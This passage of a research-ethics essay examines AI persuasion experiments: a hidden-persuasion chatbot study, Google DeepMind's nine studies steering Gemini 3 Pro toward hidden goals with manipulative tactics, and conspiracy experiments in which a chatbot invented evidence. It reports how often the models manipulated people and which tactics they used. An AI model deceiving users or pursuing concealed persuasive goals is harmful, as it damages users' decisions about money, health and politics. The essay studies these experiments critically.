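In a survey experiment, the researchers choose the topic and the participants have little to do except discuss it. The median conversation in Chen and colleagues' first study ran to seven turns, with 68 words from the participant and 614 from the chatbot. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals and fix spreadsheets may go eight weeks without mentioning any particular economic policy. Even for elections, a much broader subject, surveys put the share of US adults who have used AI for information between 8% and 40%, depending on the question, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a technology policy centre at Princeton.

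The 0.034 therefore depends on both how many participants raised the subject and how far the chatbot moved those who did. If one participant in ten raised it and the chatbot moved each of them by 0.34 standard deviations, nearly as much as in an open conversation, the average for the whole group would be 0.034. Hidden persuasion would then have worked on about 100 people, and the other participants would never have encountered it. The average would be the same if everyone had raised the subject and the chatbot had barely moved any of them. Conversation records could help to distinguish these cases, although people who bring up politics with a chatbot probably differ from those who don't.

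Researchers can remove some of this uncertainty by requiring participants to talk to the chatbot. In the trial described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and some received a set topic each day. A persuasion study built this way could ensure that everyone encountered the argument. It would show more about how strong hidden persuasion is, but less about ordinary use, and it would expose more people to the deception. The eight-week experiment waited for the topic to arise, which made it both more realistic and gentler on its participants. Few studies in this field are both.

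Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Other writers had reached similar views from different evidence. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argued that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, called the usual experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have signed up to pay attention. Figures from the 2026 US midterm campaign support these views. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that one firm's 3 million AI-assisted texts led to about 35,000 conversations, or just over 1%.

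However, a chatbot already has its user's attention, whereas a campaign text interrupts a stranger. The hidden persuader in this experiment probably lacked an occasion to argue. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could have it steer conversations towards the subject, or slant its answers on hundreds of subjects at once. The experiment tested neither, so its finding is much less reassuring about such a chatbot than about one that waits to be asked about a single policy. Small effects also add up. If the one-point shift is real, the same chatbot would change the answers of 200,000 people, on balance, among 20 million users, and some elections are decided by fewer votes than that.

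Researchers can study slant in commercial chatbots without adding any themselves. A team reporting on CITP Blog asked 160 ChatGPT users in five states to put the same election questions to their own accounts, with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly further towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. This method deceives nobody about what the chatbot is doing, but it measures only the answers. Measuring their effect on readers still requires an experiment like Kalla's.

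### How far consent may have changed the result

The participants must have known that they were in a study, because researchers had given them a chatbot and they had stated their view on the policy. They did not know that the chatbot might be arguing against that view. Researchers who say that consent ruins realism often fail to distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge, and only knowing that the chatbot might argue against one's view has been shown to matter much.

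In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Participants who received no special notice moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Labelling the content as AI-generated made no real difference. Participants who saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to conceal its goal, moved only 6.3 points and argued back more. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning had a similar effect, cutting persuasion by about 46%.

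But in experiments on conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports a gap of less than two points between people who had been told and those who had not, though the uncertainty range includes a gap of about six. The studies' results may differ because their participants learned different things. People have more reason to be suspicious when they learn that a chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose than when they learn that it will argue with them.

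Researchers therefore have a fair case for hiding the persuasion during a study, but not for hiding the study itself. Suppose that taking part made people as wary as the strongest of these warnings did and halved the chatbot's effect. The effect on unsuspecting people would then have been about 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so the main finding would hold.

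Consent might also have changed what people talked about, which warning experiments cannot detect. People who think researchers may read their messages may keep politics for another app, and those who already have a favourite chatbot may use the study's only for routine tasks. Either habit would give the study's chatbot fewer chances to persuade and make it look less persuasive than it is. A bias in the other direction is also possible. Covering an earlier persuasion experiment, PsyPost suggested that participants may have seen the AI as more neutral because they knew it was part of a scientific study.

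The experiment's length probably helped reduce these distortions, because over eight weeks people get used to a tool and stop thinking about who supplied it. A ten-minute survey is too short for that. The Zurich team avoided all these distortions by not telling anyone they were being studied, but it worked on a forum where people go to have their views challenged, which is not ordinary use either.

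### Consent, private conversations and debriefing

The abstract of Kalla's paper describes the design and results but not the consent form, ethics review, storage of conversations or debriefing. The design still determines much of what those arrangements must address.

Eight weeks is too long for the US exemption for benign interventions. Yale's ethics committee deemed Chen and colleagues' survey experiments exempt, but those participants had one short conversation each. Researchers subject to the federal rules would need an ethics committee to approve an altered form of consent for eight weeks of hidden persuasion. They could truthfully tell people that they were studying how people use chatbots and that participants would receive different versions, but not that everyone would get an ordinary assistant.

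Such consent also weakens with time. Results become more realistic if participants forget about the study, but by the seventh week someone asking for advice about a divorce may have forgotten that researchers could read the question. A short weekly reminder about who can see the conversations would address this without revealing the persuasion, though it would also make some people more guarded.

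Besides a participant's opinion of one policy, eight weeks of conversations are likely to include details about partners, children and colleagues, none of whom consented to the study. Researchers need only the passages that mention the policy to find out how often it came up, so software could mark those and delete the rest. But with thousands of participants, a few will probably write about suicidal thoughts or violence at home. The team has to decide before the study starts whether anyone will see such a message in time to help, which is impossible under the strictest privacy arrangements.

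Deleting the conversations would also make debriefing harder. Each person in the hidden-persuasion group saw different arguments. With a standard sheet, the researchers could explain that the chatbot was biased on one policy, but not which of the claims a participant remembers came from that bias. A better debriefing would show each person the relevant passages alongside the case for the other side. To do this, the researchers would have to keep those passages, linked to the person, until the end of the study. The same link would let people withdraw their data once they knew what it was for. The researchers would also need to explain that the hidden instructions concerned only one policy, because participants might otherwise reasonably doubt eight weeks of answers about their health and money.

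Participants in the open-persuasion group should also hear the opposing arguments. Nobody hid the persuasion from them, but their views moved about ten times as far as those of the hidden-persuasion group.

Researchers can sometimes disclose a deception before a study ends. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a study of 24 people in which a chatbot adapted its arguments to signals from a virtual-reality headset, at first without their knowledge. After two of the four conversations, the experimenter told participants that the headset's pulse and pupil measurements would go to the chatbot. The researchers report ethics approval, consent and a debriefing. In an eight-week study, a team could reveal the persuasion to some participants after six weeks and see whether they used the chatbot differently in the last two. This would provide some evidence about the effect of disclosure and reduce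 the time those participants spent deceived.

### What the small effect means for ethics

The result lowers the estimated harm of this design. If the groups were equal in size, the hidden persuasion changed the answers of about ten people on balance, on a subject about which people change their minds anyway. The chatbot also argued against each person's own view, which limited the harm by pushing supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions and so putting less pressure on opinion as a whole. In Chen and colleagues' first study, the chatbots argued only one side of each issue, but in the second they opposed each participant's view. Other teams could make the same change with almost no extra effort.

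However, nobody could have known the result beforehand. An ethics committee has to judge a plan on the evidence available at the time, which pointed to larger effects. In a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK, which Simon summarises, conversations with chatbots moved political attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A cautious reviewer could easily have expected eight weeks of argument to have a larger effect than one conversation. The participants needed protection suited to that possibility, and a team that failed to provide it would have been at fault even though the outcome was reassuring.

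A committee that reviews a similar plan next year can fairly count the finding in the plan's favour. It should be more cautious about doing so if the new chatbot, rather than the participant, will raise the subject, or if the subject is whether to take a medicine.

A small average effect can also hide strong effects on some people. A net change of ten answers could mean that ten people changed sides, or that 60 moved towards the chatbot's position and 50 moved away. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed 770 people through repeated conversations with chatbots and reached the conclusion in their title, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. If the same is true of hidden persuasion, the risk falls mostly on a minority whose changes barely show in the average.

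Researchers can look for that minority while a study is still running. Medical trials often have an independent committee that sees interim results and can stop the trial. A long persuasion study could survey participants halfway through and let an outsider end it for anyone whose views or mood had changed sharply. The extra survey might remind people that they were being studied, but that seems an acceptable drawback.

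Participants may object to hidden persuasion even if it did not change their views. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the chatbot's hidden instructions were persuaded less, but they found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A team that hides persuasion for eight weeks could ask participants at the debriefing whether they would still have joined if they had known about it, and publish the answers with the effect size.

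## Google DeepMind's nine studies: invented stakes and an internal ethics committee

Kalla's chatbot argued about an economic policy, and changing your mind about that does you no direct harm. People also ask chatbots where to put their savings and which pills to take, and a manipulative answer can leave them poorer or ill. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, tested its model Gemini 3 Pro on such questions in nine studies, which Akbulut and colleagues reported in March 2026. The researchers kept participants safe by inventing almost everything they stood to gain or lose, which meant lying to them. A committee inside the company supervised the work.

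### The design

The researchers ran one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. They recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups of similar size:

- With explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
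- With non-explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- The control group had no chatbot. Participants turned over six cards with short arguments, which the researchers had chosen to favour one side.

All three groups received one-sided information. The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants gave their view on a 0–100 scale before and after, and then had two chances to act on it. They could take a free action, such as signing a petition, and they could give up or risk part of a bonus.

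### One participant in the finance study

An American in the explicit-steering group, for example, uses a chatbot with the hidden goal of promoting the riskier of two funds. The researchers tell her that she is testing a new AI investment platform. She has an imaginary $1,000 to divide between the Global Market Fund, which might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, and the Future Innovation Fund, which might gain or lose 25%. She puts $700 into the safer fund.

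She then talks to the chatbot, which mixes argument with pressure. When she is asked to divide the money again, she puts $600 into the riskier fund. The researchers count this as a "flipped belief" because most of her money is now in the fund the chatbot was promoting.

The platform locks her choice and offers her a conversation with a professional adviser about applying the same strategy to her own finances. She also learns that she has an extra dollar, on top of a guaranteed one-dollar bonus, which she can keep or stake on her strategy. The platform will supposedly run the strategy against past market data. A staked dollar doubles if the strategy gains more than 5%, halves if it loses more than 5%, and otherwise stays the same. She takes a short quiz on these rules, makes her decision, and answers questions about the chatbot, her attitude to AI and her knowledge of finance.

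Participants are debriefed last, with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz on what they have just learned. They find out that nobody invested anything and that the market data and the funds did not exist.

### What the inventions protected

The researchers made up the funds so that nobody could invest real savings on the chatbot's advice. They also made up the health supplements, because a persuasive conversation about a real brand might have led someone to buy it.

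Inventing the products protects participants from the products themselves, but not from the ideas behind them. One invented remedy for inflammation was described as plant-based, with thousands of years of use and no known side effects. A participant could easily forget the remedy but still believe that plant medicines are harmless. Participants in the health studies also chose the complaint that mattered most to them (sleep, digestion or inflammation), so any mistaken idea they kept was about a problem they probably had. A debriefing that only told them the product was fictitious would not correct that idea.

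The policy studies used real questions, including work requirements for Medicaid (the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes), the taxation of private schools in the UK, and farm subsidies in India. The researchers invented only the charities and their petitions. The 3,603 participants could therefore leave with a changed opinion on a live political issue, as Kalla's participants could. But because the charities were invented, no money given under manipulation reached a real lobby group.

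The bonuses were small, at $3, £3 or ₹180 in the policy studies, and participants risked only money that the researchers had promised them. Decisions about real money reveal more than survey answers do.

The ban on misinformation protected the non-explicit group, but it did not cover appeals to fear or guilt. It also had a scientific purpose, because that group represents customers of a company that gives its chatbot a sales target without asking it to manipulate anyone. Akbulut and colleagues mention no similar ban for the explicit group, and the tactics they studied included false promises and false urgency. About a third of the participants therefore depended on the debriefing to correct anything false the chatbot had told them.

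The compulsory quiz is a good safeguard because crowd workers are paid per task and have an incentive to skip a final page of text. They also needed the explanation, because many had not noticed that the chatbot was working against them. Participants in the explicit finance group gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 when asked how far they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves.

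But a quiz tests whether people understood the debriefing, and someone can understand that a chatbot manipulated them without changing their mind back. The researchers do not report measuring beliefs after the debriefing. The debriefing also came at the end, so anyone who quit early would have missed it unless the researchers sent it to them separately.

### What the participants could not check

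The researchers also deceived the control group. They presented the cards as summaries of top search results, analysts' opinions or focus group reviews, but they had invented the reviews and the funds the analysts were supposedly discussing. They told participants in the policy studies that local non-profit organisations were partners in the research.

A suspicious participant could have discovered with one web search that the non-profits were invented, so the researchers prohibited participants from leaving the browser window during the study. The rule barred people from looking things up, an ordinary defence against manipulation, while a chatbot was trying to manipulate them. The results therefore describe people who cannot check a claim, and will overstate the effect on those who would have checked.

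Using real charities would have made the rule against searching unnecessary, and another team has tested persuasion with real donations. In these studies, however, real donations would have sent money obtained by manipulation to one side of a political dispute. The researchers could instead have let people search and excluded anyone who discovered the deception. The remaining sample would have been less curious than the public, but participants would have been free to look things up, as they are outside the study.

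Akbulut and colleagues do not state whether they paid the bonuses in full. They call the policy bonus "guaranteed" and the donations "ostensible", which suggests that people who "donated" got their money anyway. In the finance studies, there was no market replay to determine the return on staked money, so the researchers must have used some other rule. According to the published counts, at least 2,752 people committed bonus money to something that did not exist, 1,930 of them in finance. If the researchers kept any of that money, they took it by deceit. Paying everyone the maximum bonus would have cost a few thousand dollars, and the team may well have done so, but the paper should have said what they paid. It also gives two different figures for the extra bonus in India, ₹180 in the main text and ₹60 in the instructions to participants.

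In *Human Participants in AI Research*, Google DeepMind scientist McKee (2023) had already asked researchers to report average pay including bonuses, how they obtained consent, and the reference number of the ethics review. Akbulut and colleagues name their committee and the bonuses on offer, but give no average pay, reference number or account of the consent process. Readers therefore cannot tell whether participants agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them. Such omissions are common. McKee used a language model to check papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023, and found that only about 26% of those with human participants reported an ethics review and 18% reported consent.

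### What the studies found

The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the one the chatbot or cards promoted.

| Domain and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | about 49% |
| Policy: donated from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
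| Finance: staked extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Compared with the cards, the chatbot had the most effect in finance and the least in health. Finance was the only domain where it clearly changed what people did with their bonus. In health, the chatbot without manipulation instructions did no better than the cards, and was significantly worse at strengthening people's existing preferences.

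This ranking depends partly on the cards. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted option, explicit steering strengthened the preference of 49% in finance and 59% in health, so the health chatbot was more successful by that measure. It looks weaker because the health cards alone strengthened the preference of 58%, compared with 17% for the finance cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that participants found the supposed focus-group reviews unusually convincing. They also think the model's built-in caution about health made it duller to talk to, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less helpful on that topic.

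Results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK. For example, Indian participants were more willing to commit money in the health and policy studies, but their existing views were less likely to harden. These differences support the decision to recruit in India, since testing only Americans would have revealed little about Indian users.

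To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies with explicit steering and 8.8% without. Both percentages are uncertain. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set, and experts agreed with it only slightly more than expected by chance. The difference between the two conditions is probably too large for such errors to explain.

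In the policy studies, more than tripling the number of manipulative replies made no significant difference to any outcome. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity is a poor guide to efficacy, which is a fair reading of those studies. But nobody counted manipulative tactics in the finance or health studies. In health, explicit steering significantly raised the share of participants who changed sides, from 41% to 55%, so telling a model to manipulate can matter a good deal in some domains.

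The links between individual tactics and success are also hard to interpret. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Appeals to fear may be ineffective, or the chatbot may use them more when participants resist, in which case the resistance would have led to the appeals. Assigning tactics at random would distinguish these explanations, but it would require deliberately frightening some participants.

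### From a one-dollar bonus to serious harm

Akbulut and colleagues cite the *Belmont Report* in arguing that researchers cannot justify causing participants real harm. Patients in a drug trial may accept a serious risk because their doctors have explained it. Researchers studying manipulation have to conceal part of what they do, so the *Belmont Report*'s limits on concealment bar them from also putting participants' savings at risk, however useful the findings would be.

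The researchers therefore measured harmless stand-ins for harmful outcomes. No one knows how well these predict serious harm. The studies could overstate the danger, because people who gamble a free dollar without much thought may be far more careful with a pension. They could also understate it, because someone frightened by a diagnosis or a debt may be much easier to manipulate than a volunteer dividing an imaginary $1,000, and a fraudster can spend weeks on one victim.

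Another weakness of the finance task is that staking the extra dollar was sensible. If growth and decline were equally likely, a staked dollar would return $1.25 on average. On the annual figures participants saw, someone with everything in the safer fund could not lose, because a 2% fall left the dollar unchanged. These generous terms were good for participants, but they meant that the chatbot was nudging people towards a reasonable bet. The rise from 52% to 62% shows that the chatbot could influence what people did with money, but not that it could lead them into a bad decision.

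The studies are more informative about harms that are small for each person but large in total, which was one of the researchers' reasons for measuring minor outcomes. A chatbot that slightly shifts millions of people's views on a tax question affects a country without seriously harming any one person, and the policy studies measured shifts of roughly that kind.

To study larger individual harms, researchers could vary the bonus, giving some participants £1 to risk and others £50. Participants would still be risking only the researchers' money. If the chatbot's influence fell steadily as the amount rose, researchers would have some basis for predicting its influence with larger sums. Participants given larger bonuses would be more upset to learn that the investment was fictitious, so the researchers should pay everyone the full amount.

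In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Helen King (2026), Google DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility, described the work as a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world". King also cautioned that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and the studies support this caution better than they support the description. The company was exploring how to test higher-stakes situations ethically, King wrote, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Invented stakes, such as a made-up fund, will be much less useful there because participants already hold the beliefs under discussion, such as their religion.

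### Simulated participants

The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Pro with instructions too aggressive to try on people, using a second language model to play the participant. They gave the second model one of four characters, who knew either a lot or a little about the subject and were inclined either to accept the chatbot's advice or to resist it. These simulations also produced far more conversations than the team could have collected from people.

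With simulated participants, the same judging model detected manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants converse. Their explanation is plausible, because a simulated participant instructed to keep challenging the chatbot gives it more occasions to apply pressure than a crowd worker who wants to finish.

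Harsher instructions could also produce this gap, and the researchers do not report separately how much they changed the instructions for the simulations. But the rate also more than doubled with non-explicit steering, where the model was not told to manipulate, so the simulated participants' behaviour probably explains at least part of the gap. Researchers could settle the question at no extra risk to anyone by testing identical instructions on people and simulated participants before trying the harsher ones on the simulations.

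Simulated conversations work well as a safeguard when measuring a model's propensity to manipulate. They showed that the model would manipulate in most of its replies under some conditions, and no volunteer had to read those replies. A company that relied on simulations alone would have overestimated how often people encountered manipulation in these studies, which is the safer error. It also would not have learned that the health chatbot was unconvincing.

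The simulations also included a condition that the human studies lacked, in which the chatbot had no hidden goal and just helped the participant decide. In this condition, the chatbot used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of replies. A similar group of human participants would have faced less risk than any other chatbot group, and their results would have shown how much people change their minds just from talking a decision through.

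### An ethics committee inside the company

The Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC) supervised all nine studies. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as an internal review board chaired by independent academics. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, who had almost 5,000 people play a resource-sharing game, wrote in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) that academics from outside the company both staff and chair the committee. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) includes the reference number of the committee's favourable opinion on a pilot study with 30 of the company's staff. None of these descriptions includes the members' names, who appoints them, what the company pays them, or whether the company may go ahead with a study after an unfavourable opinion.

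Critics of such committees object that the company has a conflict of interest. It wants its studies done quickly, and these tests were part of the safety assessment of a product it was selling. McKee acknowledges that commercial interests can favour methods that serve the company and not the participants, and that participants have much less money and legal knowledge than the company if something goes wrong. A committee the company created can also disappear when the company changes its plans.

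DeepMind's former medical division, DeepMind Health, had an outside panel to scrutinise its work. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) named its eight members in a published annual report. After two and a half years, the company dissolved the division in a reorganisation, and the panel ended with it. A former member writes in the University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that neither of the groups that took over the work set up an equivalent. The member thought the panel had led to real improvements but had not managed to show that the company was trustworthy, partly because many similar schemes exist only for show.

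Defenders of internal committees can reply that universities review their own research too. A university gains grants and prestige from the studies its board approves, and American boards need only one outside member. If outside academics run HuBREC, it may be more independent than many university boards, because its chairs have reputations elsewhere to protect. Paying them need not compromise them. McKee recommends paying ethics reviewers, but excluding anyone who is affiliated with the research or has a conflicting interest in its outcome.

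This reply shows that being inside a company doesn't make a committee worthless. But anyone can look up the powers of an American university board, including its power to block a study, while nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell from these papers whether HuBREC has the same power. This matters because the Zurich researchers ignored advice that their committee could not enforce. The company could answer most of the objection by publishing the committee's membership and rules, and by including the committee's opinion on each study with the paper.

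Other studies reviewed in-house have disclosed more. *RealityTest* (2026) studied how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. An internal committee of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reviewed its ethics and data protection, and the researchers published the consent form, the name of the principal researcher and the minimum pay of £12 an hour. A government department reviewing its own research also has a conflict of interest, but readers can at least see what the participants agreed to.

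Even a fully independent HuBREC might not have considered what the company should release, because research ethics committees have traditionally reviewed only research involving human subjects, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap?* notes. Google DeepMind has another internal body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates its research and projects. King is one of the two executives who chair it, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The researchers do not say whether the council or anyone else reviewed the release.

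### What the company released

The paper's appendices contain the arguments on the cards, the petitions, the descriptions of the funds and supplements, the survey questions, the definitions of the eight tactics and the counts behind the results. The software that ran the conversations is also public. Other researchers can use this material to check the calculations and see how far the cards favoured one side.

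The appendices do not include the steering instructions or the debriefing. King wrote that the company was releasing all the materials needed to run such studies with people. Taken literally, that includes the steering instructions, since nobody could repeat the experiment without them. They would count as restricted material but are probably not very dangerous, because anyone can ask a chatbot to frighten people or make them feel guilty. Publishing the debriefing carries no such risk and would be more useful, because a team that copies the deception should also be able to copy the video and quiz that follow it.

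Akbulut and colleagues wrote that they aimed to release their data as well, but neither their paper nor King's announcement reports that they have. Outsiders could use the conversations to check the judging model's doubtful labels, but the conversations may include what participants told the chatbot about their health, money and politics. Before releasing them, the company would need to confirm that participants had agreed to their release, and the paper does not say what participants agreed to.

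## The conspiracy-belief experiments: giving people false claims and then correcting them

Google DeepMind's researchers ended their studies with a debriefing video and a quiz, but did not report whether people's beliefs changed back. A team led by the psychologist Thomas Costello measured this in experiments reported in 2026. The team had one chatbot, which was allowed to lie, argue for conspiracy theories, and then had a second chatbot rebut its claims. On average, participants believed the theory slightly less at the end than at the start. This is good evidence that researchers can reverse a false belief they have just created, but the team took the last measurement straight after the correction.

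### How the experiments worked

The four experiments involved 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Common topics included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the September 11 attacks, the origin of COVID-19, election fraud and drug companies. Participants rated the theory's truth from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, in which they could send at most ten messages. In the first three studies, a whole session took 22 to 26 minutes on average.

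Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards largely removed, and Study 2 used the standard version. In both studies, the chatbot could invent evidence. Study 3 also used the standard version, but with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments.

The researchers wanted people whose beliefs could move in either direction, so they screened for uncertainty. Participants had to describe a theory they could imagine being true or false, and a language model checked that the description did not express firm belief or outright rejection. Anyone who failed this check could try once more. Only people who then rated the theory between 25 and 75 went on to the conversation.

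This screening kept out committed believers, whose belief the chatbot might have strengthened. But it also selected the people whom a good argument could most easily persuade. Someone who starts at 50 and moves up 14 points has gone from not knowing to thinking the theory is probably true. Half of these undecided participants heard a case for something false, whereas in most experiments with debunking chatbots, the participants already believe a false theory and the chatbot argues against it with true information.

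The consent form warned participants that some of the information might be false. This allowed people who objected to leave, and it apparently did not spoil the experiment, since belief still rose by 12 to 14 points in the first two studies. Other evidence suggests that such warnings do little to make people wary. *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) describes an earlier study by the same researchers in which some participants saw posters about misinformation before reading invented news stories. The posters did not affect any outcome. Researchers therefore have little scientific reason to omit a warning, but they cannot rely on it to protect participants from the chatbot's arguments.

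Participants also wrote mock social media posts about their theory so the researchers could study what they would pass on to others. The posts were mock-ups because the researchers were unwilling to have participants publish conspiracy content. Real posts would have spread the false claims to people who had not consented and would not be debriefed. The chatbot that argued for the theory turned out to have little effect on what people wrote, while the debunking chatbot had a large positive effect. Publishing the posts might therefore have done less harm than expected, but the researchers could not have known that when they designed the study.

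### The correction and its numbers

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory went through a two-stage corrective debriefing. The first stage was a page of text explaining that the study was about persuasion by AI and that the chatbot might have given them false or misleading information. Participants had to answer questions to show that they understood this.

The second stage was a conversation with a new chatbot, which had the whole earlier exchange and the first chatbot's instructions. It could therefore rebut the particular claims each person had heard, which a standard debriefing sheet cannot do when everyone has heard different arguments. It was instructed to acknowledge the experience without judging the person, correct each false claim in detail and suggest ways to think critically about such claims in future. It also had to cover all of this in its opening message,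 which was sensible because participants could leave after sending a single reply. In many trials of the group's earlier debunking chatbot, a single round of evidence convinced users or began to weaken their belief, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*.

The team measured belief in the theory a third time after the correction. The figures below are points on the 100-point scale.

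| | After the false case | After the correction | Net change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | +13.6 | −19.2 | −5.8 |
| Study 2 | +11.9 | −15.4 | −3.2 |

A typical participant in Study 1 who started at 50 would have gone up to about 64 and then down to about 44. (The first two columns do not add up exactly to the third, presumably because the researchers estimated each comparison separately and a few people skipped questions.) In Study 3, where the chatbot had to be truthful, belief rose by only 4.8 points and again fell considerably after the correction.

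Participants who heard the false case and then the rebuttal left slightly better informed than they arrived, with belief three to six points below its starting level. Belief fell further among people who talked only to the debunking chatbot, by 11.2 points in Study 3 and by about the same amount in the other two studies. The correction therefore probably did not erase the false claims, since it left belief roughly five to eight points higher than debunking alone did. This comparison is imperfect because the two chatbots had different instructions, and participants met the correcting chatbot at the end of a longer session. An ethics committee will mostly care about the starting level, since researchers owe it to participants not to leave them worse off than if they had stayed at home.

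Correcting false claims is also not enough, because much of what the chatbot said was true. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in Studies 1, 2 and 3. For example, a chatbot might truthfully describe the Tuskegee study and leave the person to conclude that the government is now hiding deaths from vaccines. Since the chatbot said nothing false, a good correction has to explain why the fact does not support the conclusion, but the correcting chatbot's instructions focused on false claims.

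In Study 1, the same model wrote both the false claims and the corrections, with its safeguards removed throughout. In an automated fact-check, 10% of its claims scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy even when it was arguing against conspiracy theories, compared with 20% when it was arguing for them. The corrections were probably more accurate than its arguments against conspiracy theories, because the instructions for the corrections required verifiable facts, whereas the model was allowed to lie when arguing for either side. Still, the team could have used the standard model for the debriefing without compromising the experiment.

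Participants in the debunking group did not get the corrective conversation, although they had evidently heard some false claims too. Perhaps nobody thought they needed it because their overall view of the theory had become more accurate. But someone who rejects a conspiracy theory because of an invented statistic has still been deceived, and may repeat the statistic.

### What the last rating leaves out

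Participants gave their final rating just after reading that the chatbot had misled them, passing a test on that point and hearing a detailed rebuttal, so they knew what the researchers hoped to see. Some of the fall of 15 to 19 points may therefore reflect courtesy or a wish not to look gullible, and a single question on the same scale cannot separate this from a real change of mind. The supplementary figures report belief only before the conversation, after it and after the debriefing, so there is no later measurement to settle the question.

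The team also had no group that heard the false case and then received either no correction or only a standard debriefing. Leaving people uncorrected would have been hard to defend, but a standard debriefing would have been ethical, since most studies offer nothing better. Including that group would have shown whether the second conversation helped enough to justify the extra effort.

After the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, participants also scored slightly higher on a 15-item questionnaire about conspiracies in general, and they trusted AI more than before. Trust rose in the debunking group as well, but by less. People rated the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it. The only measure the researchers reported taking after the correction was belief in the original theory.

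The general suspicion of conspiracies may well have subsided along with it. In *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand describe earlier conversations that focused on one conspiracy theory but also weakened belief in unrelated ones. The extra trust in AI is a bigger concern, because the correction came from another AI, which was patient, polite and well informed. Participants may have left a study in which a chatbot lied to them with a higher opinion of chatbots than before. Telling them on the debriefing page that AI had misled them could have offset this, but to find out, the researchers would have had to ask the trust question again, which is only one question.

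Anyone who closed the browser after the first conversation also missed the correction. Dropping out of an online survey is easy, and people who felt uncomfortable had the most reason to do it. The researchers published diagrams of how many people left at each stage, which is more than most studies do. They could also have asked the recruitment company to send a short correction to everyone who had begun the conversation. Without some link to the transcript, they could not have rebutted the particular claims each person was given, but they could at least have told everyone that the chatbot had been free to lie.

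### Why a belief can outlive its evidence

Psychologists have long known that telling people they were deceived does not always undo the deception. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then gave them invented scores. They told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10. The experimenters then explained that they had set the scores in advance, regardless of the students' answers. The students who had been given high scores still rated their ability more highly than those given low ones. In a second experiment, observers who had watched both the test and the debriefing also kept their false impressions of the students.

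One explanation for why false beliefs outlast a correction is that people come up with their own reasons for what they are told. A student told that she scored 24 may put it down to being a good judge of character, and still believe that she is one after learning that the score was false. The conspiracy experiments encouraged this kind of reasoning, because participants had to write down why they partly believed the theory before the chatbot tried to persuade them. Rebutting the chatbot's claims may not change the participants' own reasons.

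When Ross and colleagues explained both the false scores and this tendency to the students, the students' mistaken views of their own ability mostly disappeared. Researchers who study manipulation could add such an explanation to a debriefing in two or three sentences.

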